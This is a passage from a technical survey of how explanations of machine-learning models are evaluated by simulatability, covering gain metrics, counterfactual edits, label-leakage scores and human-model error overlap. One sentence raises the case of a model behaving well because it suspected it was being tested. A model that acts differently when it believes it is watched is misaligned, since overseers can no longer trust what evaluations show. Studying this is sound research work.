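If explanations raise accuracy on a 300-item test from 70% to 80%, the number of errors falls from 90 to 60, and the NSG is 0.10/0.30, or about 33%. If they raise it from 90% to 93.3%, the number of errors falls from 30 to 20, and the NSG is 0.033/0.10, again about 33%. The first gain in accuracy is three times as large as the second, but explanations remove a third of the errors in both cases. Equivalently, NSG = 1 − (error rate with explanations / error rate without).

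Dividing by the baseline error rate makes the NSG unstable when there are few errors. On a 100-item test with a baseline of 70%, one more correct answer raises the NSG by about 3 points. With a baseline of 98%, one more or one fewer correct answer changes it by 50 points, so a single lucky guess could make an explanation look very good. At a baseline of 100%, the formula divides by zero. The NSG also can't exceed 100% but can fall far below −100%. For example, a drop in accuracy from 98% to 90% gives −400%. Mayne and colleagues point out that the variance grows as the denominator shrinks, so they want researchers to choose simulators, datasets and edited inputs carefully. When they compare models' own explanations with explanations by other models, they average the accuracies before computing the NSG. This is safer than averaging many separate NSGs, because one near-perfect baseline could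 dominate that average.

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) score each item +1 if the simulator is right only with the model's reasoning, −1 if it is right only without it, and 0 otherwise. These scores show how many predictions the explanations corrected and how many they spoiled, but their average, the gain, does not. A gain of 10 points could mean that explanations corrected 10% of the predictions and spoiled none, or that they corrected 25% and spoiled 15%, a difference that would presumably matter to a doctor relying on them.

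Accuracy also depends on how often the output changes. Hase and Potts add cues to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one of the answers, and ask a simulator to predict what the model would answer without the cue. One set of cues changed their task model's answers 35% of the time and another set 16%. A simulator that always predicts "same answer" would be right 65% of the time on the first set and 84% on the second without understanding anything. They therefore score simulators on these tests by the geometric mean of accuracy on changed answers and accuracy on unchanged answers. A simulator that never predicts a change gets every changed answer wrong, so it scores zero. Hase and Bansal dealt with the same problem by making half the outputs change.

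These tests assume that a prediction is either right or wrong. For short free-form answers, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* measures both exact matches and word overlap (the F1 score). If the model answers "Office of Western Medicine" and the simulator predicts "Western Medicine", the exact match is 0. But all the predicted words are correct and they cover half of the model's answer, so the F1 score is 2 × 1 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5), or about 0.67. Longer answers are harder to predict. Chen and colleagues point out that many different summaries would fit the explanation that a model includes named people and places in its summaries. They suggest having the simulator pick out the model's real output from a set of fakes.

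The baseline also needs a precise definition. In most tests, people in the baseline condition still see the model's original output. Mayne and colleagues also tried a baseline in which the simulator saw only the edited question. With this baseline, the explanations from the smallest of the six models they compared appeared to help most, though they had ranked low under the usual baseline. That model gave nearly the same answer to every question, so seeing one answer was enough to predict most of the others. The apparent benefit came from the answer, which the simulator now saw only when it also saw the explanation. Chen and colleagues' precision metric has no baseline, so it can't show how much of the simulator's success is due to the explanation.

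### When the task model is inconsistent

The film-review classifier always gives the same label to the same sentence. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so it may answer "yes" to a question on one run and "no" on the next. Nobody can predict such a model's answers perfectly, however good its explanations are.

A simulator does best by always predicting the model's most common answer to each question. If the model gives that answer on a share *p* of its runs, the prediction will be right a share *p* of the time, so the highest expected accuracy for any simulator is the average of *p* over all questions. If we call this average *c* and the baseline accuracy *b*, the highest possible NSG is (*c* − *b*)/(1 − *b*). With *c* at 90% and *b* at 70%, the highest possible NSG is 67%, so a measured NSG of 60% would be close to the limit.

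Mayne and colleagues had two models each answer the questions many times, and estimated this limit at 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for gemma-3-27B-it. Both models scored around 35%, so randomness accounts for about a third of Qwen's shortfall from a perfect score and a seventh of Gemma's.

Randomness can also make an honest explanation hard to test. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between two crashes that would each kill five people, and it said its choice was arbitrary. If so, its choice should vary across runs, but an experimenter who records one answer per question can't check this. Mayne and colleagues suggest asking the model repeatedly and comparing how often it gives each answer.

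Hase and Potts mostly avoid the problem by having the model always choose its most likely next word. Karvonen and colleagues keep the randomness and measure it by collecting 30 responses to each prompt and recording how often a certain behavior occurs. In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained code containing a function called randomNum, whose parameters were named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 responses, it misstated the range of numbers the function could return. After an edit that only renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it did so in 1 of 30.

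The simulator estimates how likely a given edit is to change the behavior. Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as changing the behavior if the rate moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the rate moves by 15 or less. They exclude edits that fall in between. With 30 responses per prompt, chance alone can easily move a rate by 10 points, so the gap between the thresholds means that noise affects fewer of the answers. However, many edits probably have moderate effects, and the test leaves these out.

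Repeated sampling does not reveal the best achievable score, because some effects may be impossible to foresee without running the edit. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a story whose heroine changes from Sarah to Anna after a trivial rewording. They use other language models to filter out such unstable cases, along with edits that change several things at once. They report that their conclusions are much the same without the filters. Because the best achievable score is unknown, they judge each method by its improvement over a simulator that sees only the conversation.

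### Choosing the edited inputs

The choice of *x*′ determines what the test measures, and a poor choice can make an explanation look more or less useful than it is. Chen and colleagues list this dependence as the first limitation of their method, and say that developers and users should decide which questions matter to them. Mayne and colleagues describe three problems with earlier choices of *x*′.

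Some edits produce unnatural text, such as a review saying that a film "looks a funny moment or two". Hase and Bansal admit that no real review would use the words in many of their edited ones. They include these edits because the model will still do something with such inputs, and they want to assess all of its possible behavior. That is reasonable if strange inputs matter, as they might for a spam filter under attack. But if people will use the model on ordinary reviews, the test may penalise an explanation that is accurate for those reviews because it doesn't cover unnatural ones.

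Changing one fact at a time can produce grammatical text that makes no sense. Mayne and colleagues applied an earlier method of this kind to the record of a breast cancer patient in her sixties who had reached menopause at 40 or later. The edit changed her age to between 30 and 39 and left the rest of the record unchanged. Another edit made an employee an executive on an entry-level salary. A model might respond to the contradiction instead of the changed fact, and an explanation of its original output would hardly help anyone predict that response.

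Other edits are too small to test much. If the new question is nearly a paraphrase of the old one, people can assume that the model will give the same answer and usually be right. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, people predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions that had been edited in several ways, with 100 questions for each type of edit. Four of the types followed fixed patterns:

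| Type of edit | Example | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changed assumption | Asks about a president of France instead of a king | 36% | 40% |
| Substituted term | "A car" becomes "a sports car" | 76% | 80% |
| Added context | Adds that the animal in question is a large wild tiger | 76% | 82% |
| Adjusted quantity | "All birds" becomes "some birds" | 82% | 84% |

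On questions that language models had written freely, people were right 46% to 58% of the time without explanations, and explanations changed this by 2 points at most. These differences are small for 100 questions, so we shouldn't read much into the order. The baselines vary much more, from 36% to 82%, even though the people and the task model were the same throughout. The ranking also depends on whether gains are measured in points or by NSG. Explanations raised accuracy by 4 points on changed assumptions and 2 points on adjusted quantities, but the NSG is about 6% on changed assumptions and 11% on adjusted quantities.

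An edit can also be too small because it changes only one fact. If a model treats age as a risk only in patients with high blood pressure, changing one fact at a time may never reveal that interaction. Mayne and colleagues argue that a test should change several facts together, because modern models probably combine facts in complicated ways.

Edits that change the original too much have the opposite problem, because they test outside knowledge. Mayne and colleagues take an example from Chen and colleagues' work, in which a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1. The new question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation supplies the method (compare the weights) and one of the weights, but the simulator must also know what weight the model assigns to a dollar bill. If the model assigns it half a gram, it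 will answer "no". A simulator that relies on the true weight, about 1 gram, will wrongly predict "yes", even though the model followed the method in its explanation.

Chen and colleagues anticipated this. They instruct simulators to follow the explanation wherever it is relevant and to fill any gaps with ordinary human knowledge, because testing the model's beliefs about every new subject would take too long. The rule also matches how people read explanations in practice. They fill the gaps in the same way, so if the model's beliefs are odd, the explanation really will mislead them. Still, a low score under this rule could mean either that the model's answers don't follow its explanation or that it has some facts wrong, and a developer would fix these problems differently.

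### Generated edits and real neighbours

Mayne and colleagues try to avoid all three problems by taking *x*′ from real data. They use tables of records, such as those of patients or employees, and turn each record into a short description. For each record, a program looks for neighbours, which are records that differ from it on at most two features once numbers such as age have been sorted into bands. It skips the record if it finds fewer than ten. Otherwise it builds a set by alternately adding neighbours with the same true label as the original and neighbours with the other label, and discards the set if it is too unbalanced.

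Because each neighbour is a record from the dataset, impossible combinations such as menopause at 40 in a woman of 35 should not occur, and two features can change at once. The neighbours are also close enough for the original explanation to be relevant. When Mayne and colleagues allowed neighbours to differ on up to three and then up to five features, the NSG for Qwen3-32B's explanations fell each time. They consider this natural for a measure of how well an explanation describes the model's behavior around one input. An NSG is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how far the test questions were from the original input.

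The method excludes records with few close neighbours, so it probably leaves out the unusual patients whose diagnoses a doctor would most like to understand. It also balances the test by true labels, whereas Hase and Bansal balanced by whether the model's own output changed. If a model predicts "healthy" for almost everyone, it will still do so for most of the neighbours, and predicting "no change" will work well. Most text also doesn't come in tables, so for one set of written questions about social bias, Mayne and colleagues had to use a language model to generate the edits, with an instruction to keep them possible.

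*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* uses a different kind of real data, a reading-comprehension dataset in which people wrote several questions about each passage. Here *x*′ is another question about the same passage, chosen at random. The questions are natural, and the passage contains most of the facts the simulator needs, so the pea-and-dollar-bill problem should be rarer. But two random questions about a passage may be barely related, and an accurate account of how the model answered one may not help predict its answer to the other.

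Researchers can generate questions that test exactly what an explanation claims. Chen and colleagues had language models write up to ten new questions for each explanation. One of GPT-4's explanations was that a bacon sandwich might be hard to find in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork. A new question asked whether pork belly would be hard to find there, and GPT-4 answered "no", contradicting its explanation. A randomly chosen neighbouring input would be unlikely to reveal the contradiction so directly. The drawback is that two explanations of the same answer may lead to different questions, so a higher precision for one may only mean that its questions were easier.

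Hase and Potts also have a language model write questions, by making changes such as replacing "most" with "least", but they keep only those on which the task model and the simulator disagree about the correct answer. This forces the simulator to pay attention to the task model's reasoning, because its own answer would be the wrong prediction. It also makes the test depend on the simulator, since a different one would disagree with the task model on other questions. Scores from such a test are therefore a poor measure of how predictable the task model is on ordinary questions.

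Karvonen and colleagues start from real conversations with chatbots and have an AI agent look for unexpected behavior, propose causes and test each one by editing the prompt. Edits that made no difference serve as the "no change" items. These are harder to dismiss as irrelevant than random edits, because each one tested a plausible cause. But the method can only use behavior that some edit reliably switches on or off. Karvonen and colleagues say that explanations would be most valuable where no such edit exists, for example in determining whether a model behaved well because it suspected it was being tested.

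## When an explanation gives away the answer

When people have to predict the same output that LIME explains, they can read the answer from the predicted probability in its display, as Hase and Bansal point out. This is called label leakage, and it means the simulator need not understand anything else in the explanation. Rationales also leak labels. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) give an example in *RORA*, where the question is whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. One rationale is that he is a person, that horses are bigger than people and that people can ride horses. Another is just "The answer is True". The second gives no reason, but a simulator who reads it will predict the output correctly, so a test that only counts correct predictions will rank it at least as high as the first.

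### Predicting the outputs being explained

In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, Nguyen (2018) ran one of the experiments that Hase and Bansal criticised for testing people on the explained inputs. Online workers guessed how a neural network had classified film reviews and newsgroup posts. Nguyen highlighted 10 or 20 words in each text, chosen either at random or because an explanation method ranked them as most important for the network's output. With random words highlighted, workers were right on 52% of the reviews and 62% of the posts. With words chosen by LIME or one of two other methods, they were right on 80% to 87% of the reviews and 74% to 79% of the posts.

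The methods picked words that favoured the label the network had chosen, which was what the workers had to guess. In one negative review, the writer called Steve Martin one of the funniest men alive before complaining about the film, and the network labelled the review positive. A worker who saw "funniest" and "hilarious" highlighted could guess "positive" without learning anything about how the network treats other reviews. *Don't be fooled* (2023) analyses a related case, in which a method uses the true label to choose the important features. The chosen features can then predict the label better than the whole input does, because the choice carries information about the label.

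Nguyen's workers seem to have relied on the highlighting. With ten random words highlighted, they were right on only 48% of the negative reviews that the network had correctly labelled, although reading the review should have been enough to beat chance. The highlighting had to be accurate to help. When Nguyen replaced eight of the ten words from one method with random ones, accuracy on correctly labelled positive reviews fell from 94% to 74%. The test therefore measured something about the methods, but it favoured explanations with obvious words. The network had learned to associate "quentin" and "clint" with positive reviews. When these names were among the highlighted words in a negative review that the network had mislabelled, most workers guessed wrong. Knowing about this quirk might have helped them with other reviews containing those names.

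### Adjusting the score

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, kept the same-input test for rationales and tried to correct its score. They reasoned that a simulator can be right because the output is easy to guess from the input, because the explanation gives the output away, or because the explanation's content helps in the context of the input. Only the last should count in the explanation's favour. To separate them, the simulator predicts the task model's output three times for each item *i*:

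- *a*ᵢ is 1 if it is right when it sees the input and the explanation, and 0 if it is wrong.
- *b*ᵢ is 1 if it is right when it sees only the input, and 0 if it is wrong.
- *k*ᵢ is 1 if it is right when it sees only the explanation, and 0 if it is wrong.

The difference *a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ removes whatever the simulator could already guess from the input. The third prediction is the leakage indicator. If *k*ᵢ is 1, the explanation counts as leaking. Hase and colleagues average the difference separately over the leaking and the non-leaking items, then give the two averages equal weight:

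LAS₁ = average of (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) over items with *k*ᵢ = 1

LAS₀ = average of (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) over items with *k*ᵢ = 0

LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2

Suppose that 80 of 100 explanations leak, and that they raise the simulator's accuracy on their items from 70% to 95%. The other 20 lower it from 70% to 60%. Overall, the simulator goes from 70 correct predictions to 88, a raw gain of 18 points. LAS averages the changes for the two groups, +25 and −10, which gives 7.5 points. The harm done by the non-leaking explanations has little effect on the raw gain, but LAS gives each of those 20 items four times the weight of a leaking one.

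The simulator was T5-Base, a language model with 220 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Hase and colleagues trained it on the task models' outputs, and randomly hid either the input or the explanation during training so that it could make all three predictions. They used two datasets for which people had written explanations. CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday life, and SNLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Besides the human explanations, they tested four systems built from T5:

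| Source of the explanations | SNLI: simulator accuracy | SNLI: LAS | CommonsenseQA: simulator accuracy | CommonsenseQA: LAS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 98.36% | 4.31 | 90.11% | 14.73 |
| One network that explains without seeing its answer | 93.72% | −15.83 | 81.05% | −7.07 |
| One network that explains its chosen answer | 99.97% | 4.34 | 92.31% | −1.31 |
| Two networks: one explains, the other uses the explanation to answer | 93.87% | 0.55 | 82.21% | 3.76 |
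| Two networks: one explains every possible answer, the other chooses | 99.84% | 6.74 | 88.53% | 10.32 |

The adjustment makes the most difference to the first of the four systems. On SNLI, the simulator predicted that system's output correctly 93.72% of the time, but the system's LAS was −15.83, which Hase and colleagues attribute to non-leaking explanations that misled the simulator. They retrained everything twice from different random starting points and got −5.55 and −4.66. The explanations look unhelpful in all three runs, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. The scores also depend on the choice of simulator. With another language model, RoBERTa-Large, the LAS of the human explanations on SNLI fell from 4.31 to −1.09, moving them from second to last among the three sources compared.

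### A good reason often implies the answer

By this measure, about 85% of the human explanations for CommonsenseQA leak, and about 97% of those for SNLI. Hase and colleagues write that leakage doesn't make an explanation bad, and that what matters is its content. In one of their examples, the task model's answer is that marathon runners who push themselves too hard are prone to exhaustion, and the explanation is "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". This gives the answer away, but it also offers a reason that would be hard to state without mentioning exhaustion.

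The leakage indicator can't distinguish a reason that reveals the answer from a bare restatement of the answer, since the simulator is right in both cases. It also flags explanations that give the answer away by accident. Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, point out that SNLI explanations of the form "A is not a B" usually go with the label "contradiction", so a simulator can learn to predict the label from the phrasing, regardless of A and B. In another case, the task model answered that a kosher restaurant was likely to be in New York City, and the human explanation was that it is *not* in New York City. T5 still picked the right answer from the explanation alone, presumably because the name appeared in it. LAS therefore counted the explanation as leaking, but the human annotators did not.

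Lucky guesses add to the problem. Both datasets offered three options, so a simulator that learned nothing from an explanation would still guess right about a third of the time, and LAS would then classify that explanation as leaking.

It seems better to ask whether an explanation would still help if the simulator couldn't use the parts that merely repeat the answer. LAS instead keeps the leaking explanations and gives them half the weight, so leaking still raises the score. If the baseline is 70% and a system states its answer on 99 items out of 100, accuracy on those items rises by about 30 points, which adds about 15 points to LAS. Sia and colleagues saw something like this in practice. They trained one explanation generator on full inputs and another only on labels. The second had no information about the example beyond its label, but its explanations got the higher LAS, 0.068 against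 0.047 on a scale where 1 is the maximum.

### What the grouping does to the score

When almost every explanation leaks, half of LAS depends on the few that don't. The SNLI test set has 9,824 items, so if 97% of the explanations leak, about 295 items determine half of the score, each counting about 32 times as much as a leaking one. If only one non-leaking item remained, the simulator's result on it could move LAS by 50 points in either direction. If none remained, the formula would divide by zero. This happened to Jiang and colleagues on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that require several facts. When they added "The answer is True" or "The answer is False" to the rationales, T5 could recover every answer, and LAS was undefined.

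A deeper difficulty is that the groups depend on the explanations being graded. The non-leaking items are, by definition, those on which the explanation alone led the simulator to a wrong prediction. We should expect many of these explanations to mislead it when it sees the input too, so a negative LAS₀ partly reflects how the items were sorted. Better explanations can also change groups and lower the score. To see this, split the 20 non-leaking items from the earlier example in half:

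1. On ten of them, explanations raise the number of correct predictions from 5 to 7. On the other ten, they lower it from 9 to 5. Together this is the drop from 14 to 12 in the example.
2. Someone now rewrites the first ten explanations so clearly that the simulator gets all ten items right, even from the explanations alone. These items join the leaking group.
3. The leaking group now has 90 items and a gain of 25/90, or about 28 points. The non-leaking group has ten items and a gain of −40 points.

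The raw gain has risen from 18 points to 21, and no explanation has become worse, but LAS has fallen from 7.5 to about −6. This matters more if someone trains a system to improve its LAS, as Hase and colleagues later tried to do.

Hase and colleagues defend the grouping with a causal diagram in which an explanation's content and its leakage affect the simulator separately, so that holding leakage fixed isolates the effect of the content. But content partly determines leakage, as the marathon example shows, and an easy item may make the simulator more accurate whether or not it sees the input. They also replaced the two groups with up to 100, based on the probability the simulator assigned to the correct output when it saw only the explanation. LAS typically changed by less than a point. This suggests that the scores don't depend much on where they drew the line between leaking and not leaking,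 but finer groups would still depend on the explanations.

### Measuring what a rationale adds

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, compare each rationale with a restatement of the question and answer. For the question of where mushrooms keep fresh, with the answer "refrigerator", this vacuous rationale *b* is the sentence "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." One language model, *g*′, learns to predict the answer *y* from *b* alone, and another, *g*, learns to predict it from *b* and the real rationale *r*. The score is

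REV = log *g*(*y* | *r*, *b*) − log *g*′(*y* | *b*)

If the rationale raises the probability of the answer from 60% to 90%, the REV score is log 1.5, or about 0.41. If it only repeats *b*, the score should be about zero. This corrects a flaw in LAS: on a set of commonsense questions, vacuous rationales scored high on both LAS and a simpler accuracy-based metric. On 230 of those questions, REV also ranked four sources of rationales in the same order as human raters, while the other two metrics reversed the order of two sources.

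Jiang and colleagues object that *b* already contains the answer. If *g*′ can extract it from *b*, it will predict the answer with near certainty, and even an excellent rationale will add almost nothing. They also found that a "rationale" that only repeated the question scored 0.436, because *g*′ receives the question only in reworded form.

Their method, RORA, is designed to make the evaluating model ignore leaks. First, a small model learns to predict the answer from the rationale alone, and a feature attribution method finds the words it relies on. A second model then rewrites those words to fit each possible answer, so that "The answer is True" also appears as "The answer is False" while the rest of the rationale mostly stays the same. The evaluator trains on all the versions, with a penalty for relying on anything that predicts the answer in some versions and not in others. The RORA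 score is the average increase in the log probability of the answer compared with a model that sees only the question.

Jiang and colleagues compared the metrics on StrategyQA. The scales differ, so only comparisons within a row mean anything:

| Metric | Relevant facts | Facts plus the answer | Question and answer as a statement | Answer only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
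| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| RORA without its leakage controls | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |

Only the full version of RORA scores the facts about the same with and without the answer, and well above the two rationales that contain no facts. Its scores also correlated better with human ratings of individual rationales, at 0.36 against 0.05 for REV. That correlation is still modest, and RORA doesn't check whether a rationale is true.

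RORA's weak point is its first step. Jiang and colleagues assume that a small model can't follow reasoning, so whatever it exploits must be a leak. This is plausible for questions that require several facts, but much less so for film reviews. There, "the reviewer admires its humanity" is a good reason to expect the label "positive", and a very small model could learn to exploit "admires". RORA might then remove much of the reason along with the leak.

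In *FRAME*, Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) test the metrics. They require a metric to give its highest score to a rationale that only states the task model's answer, to respond to changes in a rationale's meaning but not to changes in wording alone, and to stay stable when the task model's accuracy changes. The first requirement is nearly the opposite of RORA's aim, because it treats a rationale that only leaks the answer as ideal. Chan and colleagues can require this because they are measuring how consistent a rationale is with an answer and treat leakage separately.

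Chan and colleagues tested how the simulator's prior knowledge affects the score. On SNLI, a metric much like LAS, but without the leakage adjustment, gave the bare answer a gain of only 9 points, probably because its pretrained simulator could already predict most outputs from the input. With a simulator that had no pretraining, the gain was 55 points. To imitate this with people, they shifted every letter by one place in the alphabet, so that "hello" became "ifmmp", and five annotators had to learn the task from examples. The bare answer then raised the annotators' accuracy by 72 points, compared with 52 in plain English. Removing prior knowledge makes the rationale's effect easier to see, but it does not correct for leakage and can increase the gain from leaking. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* reports that, with anonymized class names, naming the predicted class beat every explanation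 method in its experiments. Chan and colleagues concluded that researchers should move beyond this kind of metric, since the bare answer maximizes consistency while revealing very little about anyone's reasoning.

### Asking about a different input

The counterfactual test avoids much of the problem because the simulator already has the original output, so an explanation that only repeats it doesn't help.

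Sia and colleagues remove the simulator. They use the explanation to write a new input, work out logically what the task model should answer, and then run the task model to check. Suppose a model is given a picture of a cat on a sofa and answers that it contradicts the sentence "A dog is on the sofa", with the explanation that a cat is not a dog. If that is the model's reason, it should accept the sentence "A cat is on the sofa". The explanation itself is never part of the model's input, so it can't leak the answer. On this measure, explanations generated from labels alone scored −0.245 and those generated from full inputs scored 0.126, whereas LAS ranked them in the opposite order.

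The method assumes that the explanation gives a sufficient reason and that a program can turn it into a sensible new sentence. Simple substitution can produce nonsense. For example, it would turn "the boy is outside" into "the boy is a tire swing" if the explanation were that tire swings are usually installed outside. Sia and colleagues therefore had a language model do the rewriting, which worked better but still made mistakes. They tested the method only on tasks like SNLI, where the possible answers correspond to logical relations. It would be much harder to apply to a model that writes open-ended text.

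## Predicting the model or predicting the right answer

Even when an explanation does not reveal the task model's output, a simulator may not need the explanation to predict it. Most task models are right most of the time, so people can often predict their outputs by working out the right answer themselves. Poché and colleagues found that language models acting as simulators can do much the same.

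### A high score without knowing the model

Suppose a task has two possible answers, and a person and a model each get 90% of items right. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. With only two answers, they must give the same answer when both are wrong, so they agree on 82% of items. The person could therefore score 82% on a simulation test without knowing anything about the model.

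Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, give the general formula. If the person's accuracy is *p* and the model's is *m*, then

expected agreement = *p*·*m* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *m*)

Someone who always knows the right answer scores *m*, so the strategy works better as models improve. If there are more than two possible answers, the score is a little lower than the formula gives, because the person and the model can give different wrong answers.

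A no-explanation baseline removes much of the problem, since people can solve the task themselves in both conditions. But an explanation can also make them better at the task. If highlighted words raise someone's accuracy at judging film reviews from 80% to 90%, their expected agreement with a 90%-accurate model rises from 74% to 82%. This 8-point gain in simulatability comes entirely from judging the reviews more accurately.

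People seem to start from their own answer when they predict a model's. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, showed 41 people 89 images and asked which of two labels an image classifier had chosen. One label was always the true one. Without explanations, people picked the true label 73% of the time, although the classifier had been right on only 30 of the 89 images.

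### Balancing correct and incorrect outputs

This is why Hase and Bansal balanced their test items between correct and incorrect outputs. In the formula, *m* becomes 0.5, and the expected agreement is 50% whatever the value of *p*. Someone who judges every film review correctly then predicts the model's outputs no better than a coin toss would, and an explanation that only improves people's judgement of reviews does not raise their score.

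Balancing a test to include equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs makes it unlike ordinary use. Hase and Bansal's film-review network was wrong on about 19% of ordinary sentences, so balancing gives each error about four times the weight of a correct output. This could change whether an explanation appears to help or hurt. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, where two-thirds of the outputs were errors, heat maps of the important image regions raised people's accuracy by 14 points on the errors and lowered it by about 3 points on the correct outputs, for an average gain of 8 points. If the same effects held for a classifier that errs on one image in ten, the heat maps would lower overall accuracy by about 1 point (0.1 × 14 − 0.9 × 3), although the 3-point loss is an uncertain estimate.

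An experimenter could report accuracy on correct and incorrect outputs separately, then weight the two by how often they occur in practice. This weighting works only if people would guess the same way in practice, and they may not. Hase and Bansal used a screening test to make sure participants understood that correct and incorrect outputs were balanced. Someone who knows that half the outputs are wrong has good reason to predict an error whenever a review looks slightly odd, but should do so much less often in practice, where fewer outputs are wrong.

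### When people and models make the same mistakes

Balancing also assumes that the items a model gets wrong are no harder for people than the rest. Suppose people are right on 95% of the items the model gets right, but on only 60% of those it gets wrong, perhaps because many of these reviews are ambiguous. On a balanced two-way test, someone who just gives their own answer then agrees with the model on 95% of its correct outputs and 40% of its errors. They average 67.5% without knowing anything about the model, because they often make the same mistakes.

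Hase and Bansal's participants averaged about 70% on the balanced forward test before they saw any explanations. Some of this may reflect what they learned from the 16 examples they had studied, but they could also have scored this high by making the same mistakes as the model.

Researchers measure shared mistakes with error consistency, or κ:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

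Here two observers agree on an item if both are right or both are wrong. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) explains that κ is zero exactly when the observers' errors are independent, given each observer's accuracy. If the model in the last example is right on 90% of ordinary items, κ is about 0.38. Geirhos and colleagues found values close to zero between people and image classifiers on two kinds of altered image, but *LAION-C* (2025) reports values from 0.15 to 0.45 for vision models. *LAION-C* describes the remaining differences as large, and they are, but in the example a κ of 0.38 was enough to raise the score on a balanced test from 50% to 67.5%. A low κ isn't fully reassuring either, because *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) shows that κ can't be high when two observers' accuracies are very different.

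The evidence on language models is also mixed. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) describes everyday reasoning problems on which people and models respond alike, down to individual items. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models on Dutch word puzzles and found that they were generally more accurate on puzzles that more people had solved. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles for which all three human judgments were wrong. Models also fail on questions that most people get right. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) gives a Japanese quiz question that 67% of people answered correctly with "lantern", while GPT-4o often said "torch". An experimenter therefore can't assume that models' errors are independent of people's, and should have people solve the test items themselves to check.

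### Odd rules and unfamiliar tasks

Researchers have also tried to choose tasks or models for which people's own answers are a poor guide. For a task with two answers, someone who ignores the model would score as follows:

| Test | Expected score |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary items, person and model each 90% right | 82% |
| Balanced items, independent errors | 50% |
| Balanced items, shared errors as in the example above | 67.5% |
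| Unfamiliar task, person 60% right and model 90% right | 58% |
| Only the model's errors, person 90% right on them | 10% |

Scoring only the errors is a less strict test than it looks, because someone who realises that every item is an error can score 90% by giving the opposite of their own answer. It would also favour explanations that make people suspect errors everywhere. The experimenter has to mix in correct outputs and check that accuracy on those doesn't fall.

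The right answer is a poor prediction of a model's output when the model has been deliberately trained to rely on the wrong feature. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier then labelled animals by whether there was snow. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) turned this idea into a simulation test. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), half of the test outputs were errors, so someone who always predicts the correct animal should score about 50%, while someone who has discovered the snow rule should score close to 100%.

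González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, compared two versions of BERT, an early language model, that answered questions by picking out words from a passage. The normal version had learned to answer correctly, while the odd one had learned to pick the first place in the passage where the last word of the question appeared. Participants predicted each answer and then saw the model's actual answer. Some also saw the ten words scored highest by one of two feature attribution methods, plain gradients or integrated gradients. Plain gradients measure how strongly the output responds to a small change in each word, and integrated gradients add up such responses along a path from a neutral input to the real one.

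Even after 15 practice questions, people without highlights predicted the odd model's answer only 16% of the time and gave the right answer 48% of the time. Highlights from plain gradients raised their accuracy at predicting the odd model to 69%, and highlights from integrated gradients raised it to 58%. For the normal model, accuracy was higher with integrated gradients (84%) than with plain gradients (79%), so a researcher who tested only that model would have preferred integrated gradients.

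The normal model also shows that explanations can help people with the task itself. Integrated gradients raised people's accuracy at predicting the model's answers from 45% to 84%, but they also raised the share of right answers from 46% to 88%, so we can't tell whether people learned about the model or found the right answer more easily. The odd model avoids this problem, but the highlights were visible during the test and marked the words that most affected the model's choice, so they may just have made its answer obvious. A single planted rule is also probably easier to discover than the many small quirks of a model in real use.

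### Fake hotel reviews

An unfamiliar task lets researchers use a realistic model. For the editing experiment in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues chose hotel reviews, half genuine and half fake. People can tell the two apart only about 60% of the time. A linear model that weights individual words classified 87.8% of the reviews correctly, and a BERT-based classifier 89.8%.

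The 173 participants each read 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews in about 90 minutes. For each review, they guessed the model's output and then edited the text to lower the model's confidence. They could change "My husband and I" to "We", but they couldn't add a claim that the staff were rude, because that would change the guest's experience. They made 7.5 edits per review on average, so each person saw the model's response to about 225 texts. During training, they saw the explanation only after guessing.

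For the linear model, the explanation highlighted words according to their actual weights. For BERT, one group saw LIME's highlights and another saw integrated gradients. Two more groups saw highlights from a student model, a linear model trained to imitate BERT's outputs on about 13,700 other reviews. The student matched those outputs 88.2% of the time. One of these two groups also saw a list of the student's 20 strongest cue words for each label.

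| Model | Explanation during training | Outputs predicted correctly | Test reviews flipped | Average fall in confidence at test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | None | 53.1% | 15.0% | 5.9 points |
| Linear | Its own word weights | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.9 points |
| BERT | None | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
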